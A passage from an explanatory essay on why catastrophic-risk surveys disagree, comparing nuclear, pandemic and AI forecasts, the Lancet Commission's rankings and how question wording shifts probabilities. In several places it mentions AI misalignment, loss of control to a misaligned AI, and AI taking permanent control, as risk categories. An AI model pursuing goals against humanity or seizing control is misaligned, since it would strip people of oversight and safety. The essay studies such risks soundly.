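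Participants thought a war between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause of a catastrophe, but they spread the risk fairly evenly across the five conflicts on the list. The median expert expected a package of six policies to halve the risk, and the median superforecaster expected it to cut the risk by 42%. The favourite policy was a secure crisis communications network linking all nuclear-armed states. According to the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a summary of a later article on the survey, participants attached less importance to two much-discussed reforms: a promise not to use nuclear weapons first and an end to the US president's sole authority to launch them.

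### From 10 million deaths to 800 million

The nuclear survey and the tournament have different deadlines, so comparing their probabilities requires a common unit of time. If the risk is constant, a probability P over T years corresponds to a yearly rate of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). The experts' 5% over the roughly 21 years from 2024 to 2045 comes to 0.24% a year. Williams and colleagues give yearly rates for earlier surveys, including the tournament's nuclear catastrophe questions, which they take from the tournament report.

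| Survey | Event | Respondents | Median | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, Tetlock | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 11 experts | 29% | 0.68% |
| 2005, Lugar | Nuclear attack within ten years | 79 experts | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2024 nuclear survey | More than 10 million dead by 2045 | 110 experts | 5% | 0.24% |
| 2024 nuclear survey | Same | 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.05% |
| 2022 tournament | More than 10% of humanity dead by 2050 | 12 experts | 3.4% | 0.12% |
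| 2022 tournament | Same | 88 superforecasters | 1.83% | 0.06% |

The experts' rate falls as the required number of deaths rises, as it should. It halves between the 2024 survey and the tournament, while the required number of deaths rises 80-fold. Whether that drop is reasonable depends on how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger.

For many kinds of disaster, a simple model is that the chance of exceeding a death toll falls as that toll to the power of −a. Moving from 10 million deaths to 800 million then divides the probability by 80^a:

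- If a = 0.5, the divisor is about 9, and the experts' 5% becomes 0.6%.
- If a = 1, the divisor is 80, and the 5% becomes 0.06%.

At the tournament experts' yearly rate, the chance of 800 million deaths over the same 21 years would be about 2.5%, which gives an a of only 0.16. The 2008 survey gives the same value for nuclear war, since its median falls from 30% to 10% as the toll rises from a million to a billion. For the tournament's superforecasters, a is about 0.15, based on their forecasts to 2030 for a nuclear weapon killing 1,000 people and for nuclear weapons killing 10% of humanity.

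Such a shallow slope could be a sign of scope neglect, the tendency to give much the same answer whether a question concerns thousands of people or millions. Respondents may be picturing "a terrible nuclear war" each time and giving it a similar probability. But the slope for nuclear war may really be shallow. The 2008 medians imply that one in three nuclear wars that kill a million people would kill a billion, which is a consistent view for someone who expects a limited exchange to escalate to an attack on cities.

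Respondents clearly did not ignore scale everywhere, given the 1,200-fold fall for natural pandemics. Their answers also do not follow a single power law across the whole range. In the tournament, the superforecasters' nuclear forecast for 2030 was 500 times lower for extinction than for the death of 10% of humanity, though extinction means only about ten times as many deaths. They evidently thought it would be much harder to kill the last people than the first 800 million.

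The superforecasters' answers are harder to defend when the two surveys are compared. Their tournament rate implies a 1.3% chance of 800 million deaths between 2024 and 2045. In the 2024 survey, their median estimate for 10 million deaths over the same period was 1%. No single forecaster could consistently hold both views, since a war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million. But these were different samples taken two years apart, and half of the 2024 answers lay between 0.15% and 2.3%, so chance alone could produce the reversal. The timing may also have mattered. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that participants in 2022 most often mentioned a scenario in which Russia used a nuclear weapon after a defeat in Ukraine or a threat to Putin's regime.

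A better test would show one threshold to half of a sample and the other threshold to the rest, so that nobody could compare the two. People who see three thresholds side by side, as in 2008, know that their estimates should fall as the threshold rises, and will probably make them do so.

### Several kinds of catastrophe in one category

Many of the harms that Saeri and colleagues wanted to compare don't kill people directly. Their Delphi study covered 24 AI risks, from discrimination to weapons, over the five years to late 2030. It ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Participants estimated severity only for risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts were qualified to judge each risk.

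For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and again assuming that governments and companies would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. In the first scenario, the study's mean estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With precautions, it remained above 10% for five risks and fell below 5% for none.

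The next table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, and misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones.

| AI risk | Average severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
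| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |
| Misalignment | Below 3.44 | About 17% | 9% |

False information ranks above misalignment on average severity but below it on the chance of catastrophe. A risk that will very probably do substantial damage can have a high average severity even if the worst outcome is unlikely. The same expert answers therefore produce different rankings depending on which measure is used.

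The meaning of "catastrophic" is less clear. The top level of the scale had a separate description for each of ten areas of harm. More than a million deaths qualified, as did a financial loss of $100 billion, a total surveillance state, or a worldwide breakdown of truth and trust. An expert could have mass deaths in mind when estimating the risk from weapons, and the collapse of public debate when estimating the risk from false information. The resulting percentages appear in the same column but may describe events that few people would consider equally bad.

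Saeri and colleagues warn that the anchors might not be equivalent, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Experts may also have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. During a pilot, the researchers raised the lower limit for catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year. They left the upper limit for "severe" at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. They add that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% line.

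The experts did not estimate the probability that at least one of the 18 risks would lead to catastrophe. It would be 85% if the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance. Saeri and colleagues caution against inferring a combined probability, since the same events could cause several of the outcomes together.

They also compare their results with the tournament, where the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.01% among superforecasters and 0.35% among AI experts. They attribute these lower figures to the tournament's threshold of 800 million deaths. That surely explains part of the gap, but the Delphi estimate for dangerous capabilities alone is about 60 times the AI experts' figure for all of AI. In the 2008 survey, raising the death toll a thousandfold only halved the median for AI. Unless the Delphi experts thought the probability of an AI disaster fell much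 faster with its size than the 2008 respondents did, most of the gap must have other causes, probably including the Delphi study's use of financial and intangible harms. The Delphi study also reports means, which a few high answers can pull upwards, while the tournament figures are medians.

### What a different deadline changes

Different deadlines are easier to adjust for than different definitions, as long as the yearly risk is roughly constant. The experts in the 2005 Lugar survey seem to have assumed that it was. They gave a nuclear attack a 10% chance within five years and a 20% chance within ten, close to the 19% that a constant rate would imply. Converting estimates to the same period can also reveal disagreement. The 20% estimate from 2005 covers ten years, while the 29% estimate from 1997 covers fifty. At the 2005 rate, the chance over fifty years would be about 67%.

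In the tournament, the superforecasters also treated nuclear catastrophe as a roughly constant danger. Their forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 all work out at between 0.05% and 0.063% a year. Spreading their long-range AI forecast evenly over the years would badly misrepresent their views, because they expected nearly all of the danger to come after 2030. Their 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 averages about 0.005% a year, which would give 0.04% by 2030, but their median forecast for 2030 was 0.0001%, some 400 times lower.

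A deadline can change a ranking when yearly risks grow at different rates. If two threats each had a constant yearly risk, the larger would stay ahead at every date. In the superforecasters' extinction forecasts, AI overtakes nuclear war at later dates only because they expected the danger from AI to grow faster. The yearly risk of nuclear extinction also rises about eightfold between their 2030 and 2100 forecasts, although the yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe hardly changes. Difficulty in estimating very small probabilities may explain this rise better than a belief that later wars would be deadlier, because they expected arsenals to grow only modestly, from 12,700 warheads in 2024 to 13,500 in 2040.

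The Delphi experts' 21.5% chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities within five years is equivalent to 4.7% a year. If that rate held, a catastrophe would be about 97% likely within 75 years, which is an equally odd result. The experts never made that longer forecast, and they may have expected the next five years to be unusually dangerous or thought that society would adapt.

The deadline explains very little of the gap between Ord and the superforecasters. At a constant rate, Ord's 10% for AI by 2120 becomes about 8% by 2100. The definition of harm could explain far more, and the superforecasters' catastrophe figures give a rough upper limit on how much. If every engineered pandemic that killed 10% of humanity also permanently ruined humanity's prospects, the figure to compare with Ord's would be the superforecasters' 0.8% for such a catastrophe, not their 0.01% for extinction.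 With the dates aligned, the 330-fold gap would then shrink to about threefold. For AI, the same assumption would reduce a 26-fold gap to about fourfold, and perhaps further, since AI could take permanent control without killing anyone.

Few people would accept that assumption, because it rules out recovery from any disaster on this scale. Even with it, the superforecasters' figure for nuclear war would rise to 4%, still five times their figure for engineered pathogens. They would rank pathogens above nuclear war, as Ord did, only if they believed that a catastrophic pandemic was more than five times as likely as a catastrophic nuclear war to leave humanity unable to recover.

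## Which threats are listed and what puts one first

Even when two studies use the same threshold and deadline, they can rank threats by different criteria. The "top risk" may be the most probable threat, the one that would do the most damage if it happened, or the one with the largest expected harm (probability multiplied by damage). It may also be the threat whose harm people could most easily avoid, the most neglected one, or the one that worries respondents most.

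Three invented threats show the difference. X is certain to happen and will kill 30 million people, and good policy could prevent 80% of the deaths. Y has a 5% chance of killing a billion people, and good policy could prevent 10% of the expected deaths. Z has a 0.5% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and good policy could prevent 25% of the expected deaths.

| Criterion | X | Y | Z | Order |
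|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 100% | 5% | 0.5% | X, Y, Z |
| Deaths if it happens | 30 million | 1 billion | 8 billion | Z, Y, X |
| Expected deaths | 30 million | 50 million | 40 million | Y, Z, X |
| Avoidable deaths | 24 million | 5 million | 10 million | X, Z, Y |

Four forecasters who agreed on every number could still publish four different rankings if they ranked threats by different criteria. A ranking by neglect would need further data, such as current spending. If governments already spent $50 billion a year on threat X and almost nothing on threat Z, the next million dollars might save more lives if spent on Z. A ranking by worry can't be derived from the numbers.

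The last two rows also depend heavily on the probability of Z, which nobody can check. At 0.7% instead of 0.5%, Z would have the most expected deaths (56 million), and at 1.3% it would also have the most avoidable deaths (26 million). Superforecasters and AI experts differ eightfold on the probability of extinction from AI, which is more than enough to reorder a list.

### Why obesity outranked climate change

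The *Lancet* Commission ranked 15 of its 17 threats by avoidable harm. The commission has 35 members, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Эксперты назвали главные угрозы гибели человечества к 2100 году* (2026). Europa Press's *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) reports that they examined hundreds of possible threats and kept those that were most dangerous and that governments, funders and industry could realistically act on.

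The members measured harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death, and COVID-19 cost about 500 million of them. For each threat, they modelled a plausible best and a plausible worst future from 2025 to 2100. The difference between the two, in expected DALYs, is the avoidable loss, as the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* explains. Europa Press gives the result for six threats:

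| Threat | Avoidable loss by 2100, in billions of DALYs |
|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 |
| Climate change | 1.89 |

If the commission had not set the two extinction threats apart, AI would be fourth at best and nuclear conflict fifth at best.

Journalists therefore put different threats first. The Euronews headline *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) leads with AI, whereas Stoppel's *Die größten Gefahren für die Menschheit* (2026) reported that the commission considered quite different threats even more consequential than AI and nuclear war. Euronews' choice is defensible if threats are ranked by extinction potential, and Stoppel's if they are ranked by avoidable loss. McIntyre's *AI Leads List Of Threats To End Humanity By 2100* (2026)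 is harder to defend because the article puts climate change, armed conflict and pandemics at the top of the list, although the figure for climate change is about a twelfth of the figure for obesity. Kommersant misreported the commission's threshold of a billion healthy years as a billion people.

Climate change ranks low partly because the commission counted only the harms it could measure. Its figure is the difference in harm between about 1.8°C and 4.4°C of warming, and it covers direct harms such as extreme heat and air pollution. Europa Press notes that it leaves out displacement, drought and effects on mental health. The count also stops in 2100, before much of the harm from today's emissions would occur.

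The commission also uses "avoidable" in an unusual sense, to mean the gap between the worst and best futures, which includes harm that may never happen on the world's present course. Suppose a threat would cause 10 billion DALYs in the worst case, 6 billion on current trends and 2 billion in the best case. The commission's method gives an avoidable loss of 8 billion, although better policy would prevent only 4 billion compared with current trends. A threat can therefore rise in the ranking because its modellers chose a more severe worst case.

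Sources also differ on the rule for getting onto the list. Anderson quotes Natalia Kanem, one of the commission's two chairs, saying that each of the 15 threats would cause a billion DALYs in the reference scenario, the commission's baseline forecast. Dockrill describes the threshold as a billion potentially avoidable DALYs. A disease that would cause a billion DALYs whatever governments did would meet Kanem's threshold but not Dockrill's.

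Low educational attainment comes second partly because DALYs count only healthy years lost, and people who are never born lose none. Dockrill reports that better education would reduce the burden of disease both by improving health and by slowing population growth. If humanity went extinct, DALYs would likewise count the remaining years of everyone then alive, but nothing for the generations that would have followed. Ord thinks extinction is so bad in large part because those generations would be lost. The commission partly makes up for this omission by putting extinction threats in a separate group, but the 10.4 billion for AI still leaves out future generations.

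### How far the odds move AI

The figure for AI depends on odds that the commission took from forecasters. Europa Press reports that preventing nuclear conflict could avoid about 133 million deaths and 9.35 billion DALYs, or about 70 DALYs per death. At that rate, the extinction of 9 billion people would mean a loss of 630 billion DALYs. The superforecasters' 0.4% chance of extinction from AI would then add 2.5 billion DALYs to the expected loss, not much more than climate change. The AI experts' 3% chance would add 19 billion, more than low education.

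These numbers are rough. Some of the nuclear total presumably comes from illness among survivors, so 70 may be too high for extinction. The calculation also ignores AI disasters that would leave survivors, and it treats the whole loss as avoidable. But the ratio between the two results doesn't depend on the 70. AI would have moved several places in a list ordered by expected harm, whichever group the commission had believed.

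A similar check on nuclear conflict gives a different result. The tournament's medians for nuclear extinction by 2100, 0.074% and 0.55%, imply only about 7 million and 50 million expected deaths in a population of 9 billion. Nuclear conflict is in the top group because it could cause extinction, but unless the commission used much higher odds, most of the 133 million avoidable deaths it counted probably come from wars that leave survivors.

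### Severity scores and neglected problems

In recent editions of the World Economic Forum's survey, respondents have scored the likely severity of each risk from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten, and the Forum has ranked the risks by their average scores. Respondents do not estimate deaths or healthy years lost.

The right score for a threat like Z is unclear. A respondent who thinks about how bad it would be will give it a 7, while one who thinks about how much harm to expect over ten years may give it a 1, because it almost certainly won't happen. If half of the respondents reason each way, Z averages 4, a score nobody gave it, and ranks below a familiar problem that everyone scores at 5.

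A seven-point scale also can't show large differences between the most severe risks. Z would kill about 270 times as many people as X, but a respondent who has given X a 6 can rate Z only one point higher. Averages on such a scale show which risks many people consider serious, but they can't show how much worse human extinction would be than a very bad decade.

The Forum's respondents ranked AI fifth over ten years, but they probably weren't thinking of human extinction. Their concerns about AI were mostly lost jobs and military misuse, and the Forum's report doesn't list human extinction as a risk. Asked about broad categories, 40% of respondents expected global catastrophic risks to loom from environmental causes within ten years, against 18% for geopolitical causes and 12% for technological ones. The 2022 tournament did not directly ask about catastrophe or extinction from any of the four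 risks that ranked above AI in the Forum's ten-year list, so the two studies can hardly contradict each other on whether those four are worse than AI.

The *One Earth* scan ranked emerging or neglected contributors to global catastrophic risks, not the risks themselves. Cremades describes such a risk as roughly something that could kill a quarter of humanity or severely disrupt systems on which everyone depends, such as food, energy or governance. William Sutherland, one of the scan's two leaders, has long run similar exercises in conservation. Participants in those conservation scans propose issues, score them privately, discuss a shortlist and score it again. An issue gains points for being new as well as important.

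A search for new or neglected problems will tend to pass over well-known dangers. Neither nuclear war as such nor a natural pandemic is among the 15 issues, though Cremades names both as examples of global catastrophic risks. AI in nuclear weapons systems comes first, which is a claim that this route to war deserves more attention than it gets. People who disagree about the probability of nuclear war could all accept that. The ranking can't mean that AI in these systems is more likely to cause a catastrophe than nuclear war is, because any nuclear war that AI helped to start is also a nuclear war.

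### One disaster, several headings

Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI system to design a virus, and the resulting pandemic kills a billion people. The disaster could count as an AI risk, a biological risk or a form of terrorism. The choice of category changes the ranking, even if nobody changes their mind about how likely the disaster is.

In a hypothetical example, four events that cannot overlap have these chances of happening this century: a nuclear war (4%), an AI disaster that involves no pathogen (3%), a pandemic designed with AI (2%) and a pandemic engineered without AI (2.5%).

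| Where AI-designed pandemics go | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under AI | 5% | 2.5% | 4% | AI |
| Under engineered pandemics | 3% | 4.5% | 4% | Engineered pandemics |
| In a separate entry, at 2% | 3% | 2.5% | 4% | Nuclear war |

A list could also count AI-designed pandemics under both headings, which would put AI first at 5% and engineered pandemics second at 4.5%. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know how much risk depends on AI and how much on biology, but the list's total would count their 2% twice.

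Attribution might explain why Ord and the superforecasters ranked engineered pandemics and nuclear war in opposite orders. Suppose the superforecasters expected a fifth of their 0.38% for AI extinction to come through an engineered pathogen, and counted it under AI. Moving that fifth would raise their figure for pathogens from 0.01% to about 0.09%, just above their 0.074% for nuclear war. Medians don't add up exactly, so this only illustrates that a small change in attribution could reverse the order. Attribution can't account for the whole gap between their estimates for engineered pandemics, though. Even if every AI extinction involved a pathogen, the superforecasters' figure would be about 0.39%, and Ord's 3.3% would still be more than eight times higher.

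The *Lancet* Commission counted AI-designed bioweapons under "malicious use of AI", a category that is wider than its label suggests. *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) describes several other paths that the commission included, among them the collapse of governments, the deliberate destruction of financial systems, and loss of control to a misaligned AI system. The last of these requires no malicious human. A narrower category would have had a smaller burden, and readers who take the label literally may think that the commission ignored misaligned AI, the danger that concerned Ord most.

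Forum respondents, by contrast, find some AI dangers listed under other headings. HIFA's *The Lancet Commission on rethinking misinformation, health, and human security* (2026), a forum post about a different commission, notes that the Forum ranks misinformation above armed conflict and cyber insecurity in the short term. AI can produce false news and help hackers, but misinformation and cyber insecurity have their own entries, separate from "adverse outcomes of AI technologies". This may partly explain why AI itself ranks only 30th over two years. In the *One Earth* scan, the "collapse of the truth in the age of AI" is an AI issue and ranks ninth, while a more general decline in people's ability to work out what is true ranks sixth.

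Merging and splitting affect familiar threats in the same way. Dockrill says the commission's figure for obesity includes the effects of poor diet and low physical activity. Smoking, alcohol and high blood pressure are each listed separately. If the commission had split obesity into its three parts, the largest would have needed about 70% of the combined figure to stay ahead of low education. Rutter, Wabnitz and Nambiar (2026), in *The Lancet Commission on improving population health post-COVID-19*, merge threats much further, naming only three major threats to population health: non-communicable diseases, outbreaks of infectious disease and environmental degradation. Most of the harm from obesity, smoking and high blood pressure would fall under the first, which kills more than 43 million people a year.

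Splitting a threat into several entries can also make it look bigger. By Cremades's count, five of the 15 *One Earth* issues centre on AI and six on climate change. Merging each set into one entry would leave a list of six, with AI appearing once instead of five times. Splitting makes a threat more prominent when readers judge it by how often it appears, but less prominent when they compare the probability or burden of each entry.

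### Threats that never reach the list

The *Lancet* Commission left out asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes as too unlikely to matter this century. RAND (2024), an American research institute, gave asteroid and comet impacts their own team in its assessment of global catastrophic risks, as it did AI and nuclear war. The commission's omission makes sense by its own measure. If extinction would mean losing 630 billion DALYs, a threat must have about a 0.16% chance of causing extinction for its expected loss to reach a billion DALYs. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from all non-anthropogenic causes combined at 0.0043%, an expected loss of about 27 million DALYs.

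Mirror life refers to hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Some researchers fear that mirror bacteria could spread widely because immune systems might fail to recognise them. Dockrill reports that the commission left mirror life out because nobody has created it and it is too early to quantify the danger. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a summary of a podcast with the commission's other chair, gives the same reason.

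No AI system has caused a mass-casualty disaster either, but the commission assessed AI using forecasters' estimates instead of historical data. It could have done the same for mirror life. The estimates would have been very uncertain, but when a threat is left off the list, readers can easily assume its risk is low. A 0.2% chance of extinction from mirror life would have been enough to pass the billion-DALY threshold.

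The 17 threats also have no obvious place for a pandemic engineered without AI, since the commission lists only natural pandemics and AI-designed bioweapons. Ord ranked engineered pandemics second only to AI. According to Cribb, the commission also judged that exposure to plastics, pesticides and heavy metals was not yet quantified well enough for reliable predictions. Its ranking therefore covers threats that its members could quantify or for which they were willing to use someone else's estimate, so readers can infer little from the omissions about how dangerous the missing threats are.

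### Ranking causes that threats share

Some of the trouble with categories comes from treating threats as separate. Cremades argues that if governments deal with threats one at a time, new ones will keep arising from the same causes. The causes identified in the *One Earth* paper include fragile supply chains, ecological breakdown, the hasty use of powerful technology and institutions that can't coordinate. Weak institutions make every other risk worse. Extreme heat, nuclear winter, changes in the ocean and the collapse of trade hubs would all damage the world's food supply.

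A simple calculation gives the argument some support. If a more resilient food system saved 5% of the victims of each of the invented threats X, Y and Z, it would prevent 1.5 million, 2.5 million and 2 million expected deaths, or 6 million in all. That is more than policy aimed at Y alone could achieve, but a ranking of separate threats would not show this option. The *Lancet* Commission's members also stressed how closely their threats are connected, and some of their entries, such as low education and income inequality, are really causes of the others.

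But shared causes are much harder to compare than single events. A nuclear war would have a date and a death toll, and forecasters can give it a probability. "State capacity deficits", second in the *One Earth* list, is a condition that most countries have to some degree, so it is unclear what would count as its happening by 2050.

Their contributions also overlap. Suppose a nuclear war can start only if an AI warning system raises a false alarm and the two governments have no working hotline. If the expected toll is 100 million deaths, either fixing the warning system or installing a hotline would prevent all of them. Attributing 100 million avoidable deaths to each cause and adding them gives twice the real total. For the same reason, Dockrill warns against adding up the commission's burdens, which its researchers calculated separately for each threat.

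Economists can divide credit between joint causes using the Shapley value, a standard method that averages what each cause adds over every possible order of introducing them. It generally requires an estimate for every combination of causes. Two causes have four combinations, including the one with neither, but the 15 *One Earth* issues have 32,768, which is more than any panel could estimate.

A more practical approach is to take one well-defined disaster and ask how much each change would reduce its probability, as Williams and colleagues did for policies in their nuclear survey. A panel could ask the same question about state capacity or food reserves for each disaster it cares about. The panel would still need to decide how to weigh a billion deaths from famine against a small chance of extinction, and people who agreed on all the probabilities could still disagree about that.

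## How question format and averaging change the number

Even when forecasters agree on the definition, the deadline and the criterion, many don't have a number in mind. Someone may think only that AI could kill everyone but is very unlikely to. Survey organisers need that person to give a probability, which they then combine with everyone else's. The question format and the type of average can change the published figure by much more than the eightfold gap between superforecasters and AI experts.

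### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute found a very large effect of this kind in a public survey it ran alongside the 2022 tournament. The 912 respondents were college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US according to Bridget Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute. They first answered in percentages. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates.

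In a follow-up survey, the organisers showed people from the same sample ten events with their probabilities. The list included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1 in X chance" for each threat.

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | First figure divided by second |
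|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The estimates differed by a factor of several hundred thousand between the two questionnaires, presumably not because respondents had become that much more optimistic. In both versions, the median for extinction from any cause was two to two and a half times the median for AI. Respondents seem to have had a fairly stable sense of how the two dangers compared, but almost no sense of how large either was.

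The second set of answers is probably too low, even though respondents had more information when they gave it. The figure of 1 in 15 million is about 650 times lower than the superforecasters' median for extinction from natural causes alone, the category with the best evidence. The superforecasters could be wrong about asteroids and volcanoes, but an error that large would be surprising. The first set may be just as far off in the other direction. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger suggested that people who write down a low number often can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000. He gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist and answered about 15% when a journalist asked for her probability that AI would cause human extinction.

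The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency of uncertain estimates to drift towards a number the person has just seen or thought of. "1 in X" brings lotteries and lightning to mind, so respondents look for an X in the millions. Percentages push estimates up, because nearly all the percentages people meet in daily life lie between 1 and 100. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that probabilities below 1% need decimals when written as percentages, and that frequencies may be more useful for such rare events.

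Modesty can also push percentages up. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes must estimate the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. He thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure there won't be one, so he says 5%. That is roughly 700 times the scientific estimate of about 1 in 14,000. He treats his ignorance about the event as a reason to think it fairly likely, and a percentage scale makes this mistake easy because 5% looks like a small number.

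### Separating the format from the examples

The institute changed two things at once, the response format and the list of examples, so nobody can tell from its survey how much each contributed. The "1 in X" question also came second, after respondents had thought about the subject. A cleaner experiment would randomly divide people into four groups, one for each combination of format (percentages or "1 in X") and examples (with or without).

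The institute varied the examples in later work. When the organisers removed the rarest events from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. Karger thinks these people may be badly miscalibrated, or may just be trying to convey that the risk is very low. Either way, their estimates depended on how low the organisers' list went.

Persoskie and Downs (2015) had already tried to separate the effects of format and context for more ordinary dangers. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* describes three experiments in which people estimated the likelihood of rare hazards on different numerical scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". Some also saw the probabilities of other risks for comparison. The choice of scale strongly affected the estimates, and just as much when people saw the comparisons. The comparisons also reduced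 gross overestimates of rare events. On this evidence, both of the institute's changes probably mattered.

Examples can also push estimates up. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely a person in the US was to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. He then told her the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably killed more people than lightning and revised her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. The lightning example helped because she could think of reasons why stings should be more or less common. It is much harder to say whether extinction from AI is more or less likely than a death by lightning, and a respondent who can't make the comparison may be influenced only by the size of the number.

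Researchers can at least test formats on questions with known answers. Karger described a large experiment, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, on how people forecast events of low and medium probability. After the first few hundred participants, some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, though he was not sure this would hold up. Even if it does, researchers will still have to argue that a format that works for risks with known answers, such as bee stings, also works for a danger with no record of past cases.

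### Clinicians and the small end of the scale

Professionals can be sensitive to format too. The best evidence comes from forensic psychiatrists and psychologists, who estimate how likely patients are to become violent. Slovic and Monahan (1994), in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, first tried two scales on 191 people, mostly university students. Everyone read the same 32 short descriptions of invented patients and estimated the chance that each would harm someone within three years. One group chose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The other group's scale had extra options at the low end, including 1 in 1,000, 1%, 2% and 5%, and stopped at "greater than 40%".

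| | Scale in steps of ten | Scale with small options |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of harm | 44% | 12% |
| Share of answers at 10% or below | 10.8% | 67.7% |
| Patients judged dangerous | 37% | 30.5% |
| Typical probability at which "dangerous" began | 60% | 20% |

The average probability fell by almost three-quarters, while the share of patients judged dangerous fell by less than a fifth. On both scales, participants typically started calling a patient dangerous about 60% of the way along the list of options. They seem to have chosen a position on the scale and paid little attention to its number.

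The two groups also put the patients in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.95 between their average estimates for each patient. If this carries over to global catastrophic risks, a change of format will undermine a claim such as "the risk is 5%" far more than a claim that one threat is worse than another, provided that respondents judged both threats on the same scale.

Slovic and Monahan repeated the study with forensic clinicians and found the same dependence on the scale. A later study, *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000), collected questionnaires from 409 psychiatrists and psychologists, who judged summaries of real cases. Clinicians again gave lower probabilities when their scale offered more small values to choose from. The effect persisted when they were given instructions on how to make such judgements, and when they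 were asked for frequencies (how many patients out of a certain number) instead of probabilities.

Frequencies also produced lower estimates than probabilities did. Yet for the same stated likelihood, clinicians considered the patient a higher risk if they had expressed it as a frequency. Both findings make sense if "1 in 100" sounds more alarming than "1%", perhaps because it makes people picture the one violent patient. Someone with a mild worry would then choose a smaller number when answering with a frequency. The same effect might explain part of the public's drop to 1 in 15 million.

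### Three ways to ask AI researchers about extinction

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, following similar surveys in 2016 and 2022. The answers are now three years old and date from the year after ChatGPT appeared. They remain useful for studying wording because the organisers randomly gave each participant one of three questions about extinction.

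All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause and the deadline:

| Cause and deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

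AI advances could lead to extinction without humans losing control of AI, for example if people used it to kill everyone deliberately. The second question therefore describes a narrower event than the first and should have a lower probability, but its median was twice as high. The difference between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2022 survey had the same pattern. A specific story probably makes an outcome easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year deadline to the first question lowered the mean slightly and left the median at 5%.

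Depending on the question, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. The 51.4% must come from the question about control, the only one with a median as high as 10%. Newspapers could therefore have reported either that most AI researchers saw at least a 10% risk or that most did not.

Nearly all the participants also answered a more general question, in which they had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for extremely bad outcomes was again 5%, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%, but the mean was only 9%. Largely the same people gave a mean of about 17% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, even though extremely bad outcomes should include both, and assuming that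 such machines exist should raise the probability further.

The choice of question also affects whether researchers appear to have become less worried. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean estimate for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. Meanwhile, the mean for extinction from AI advances rose from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the mean for loss of control fell only from 20.5% to 19.4%.

Forecasts of dates varied even more. Half of the participants named the year by which such machines had a 50% chance of being possible, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. The combined forecast was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the forecast from 2047 to 2116, although a machine that can do every task would seem able to do every job. Grace and colleagues point out that the two sets of questions also differed in other ways,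 so wording may not explain the whole 69-year gap.

### Round numbers, zeros and answers that must add up

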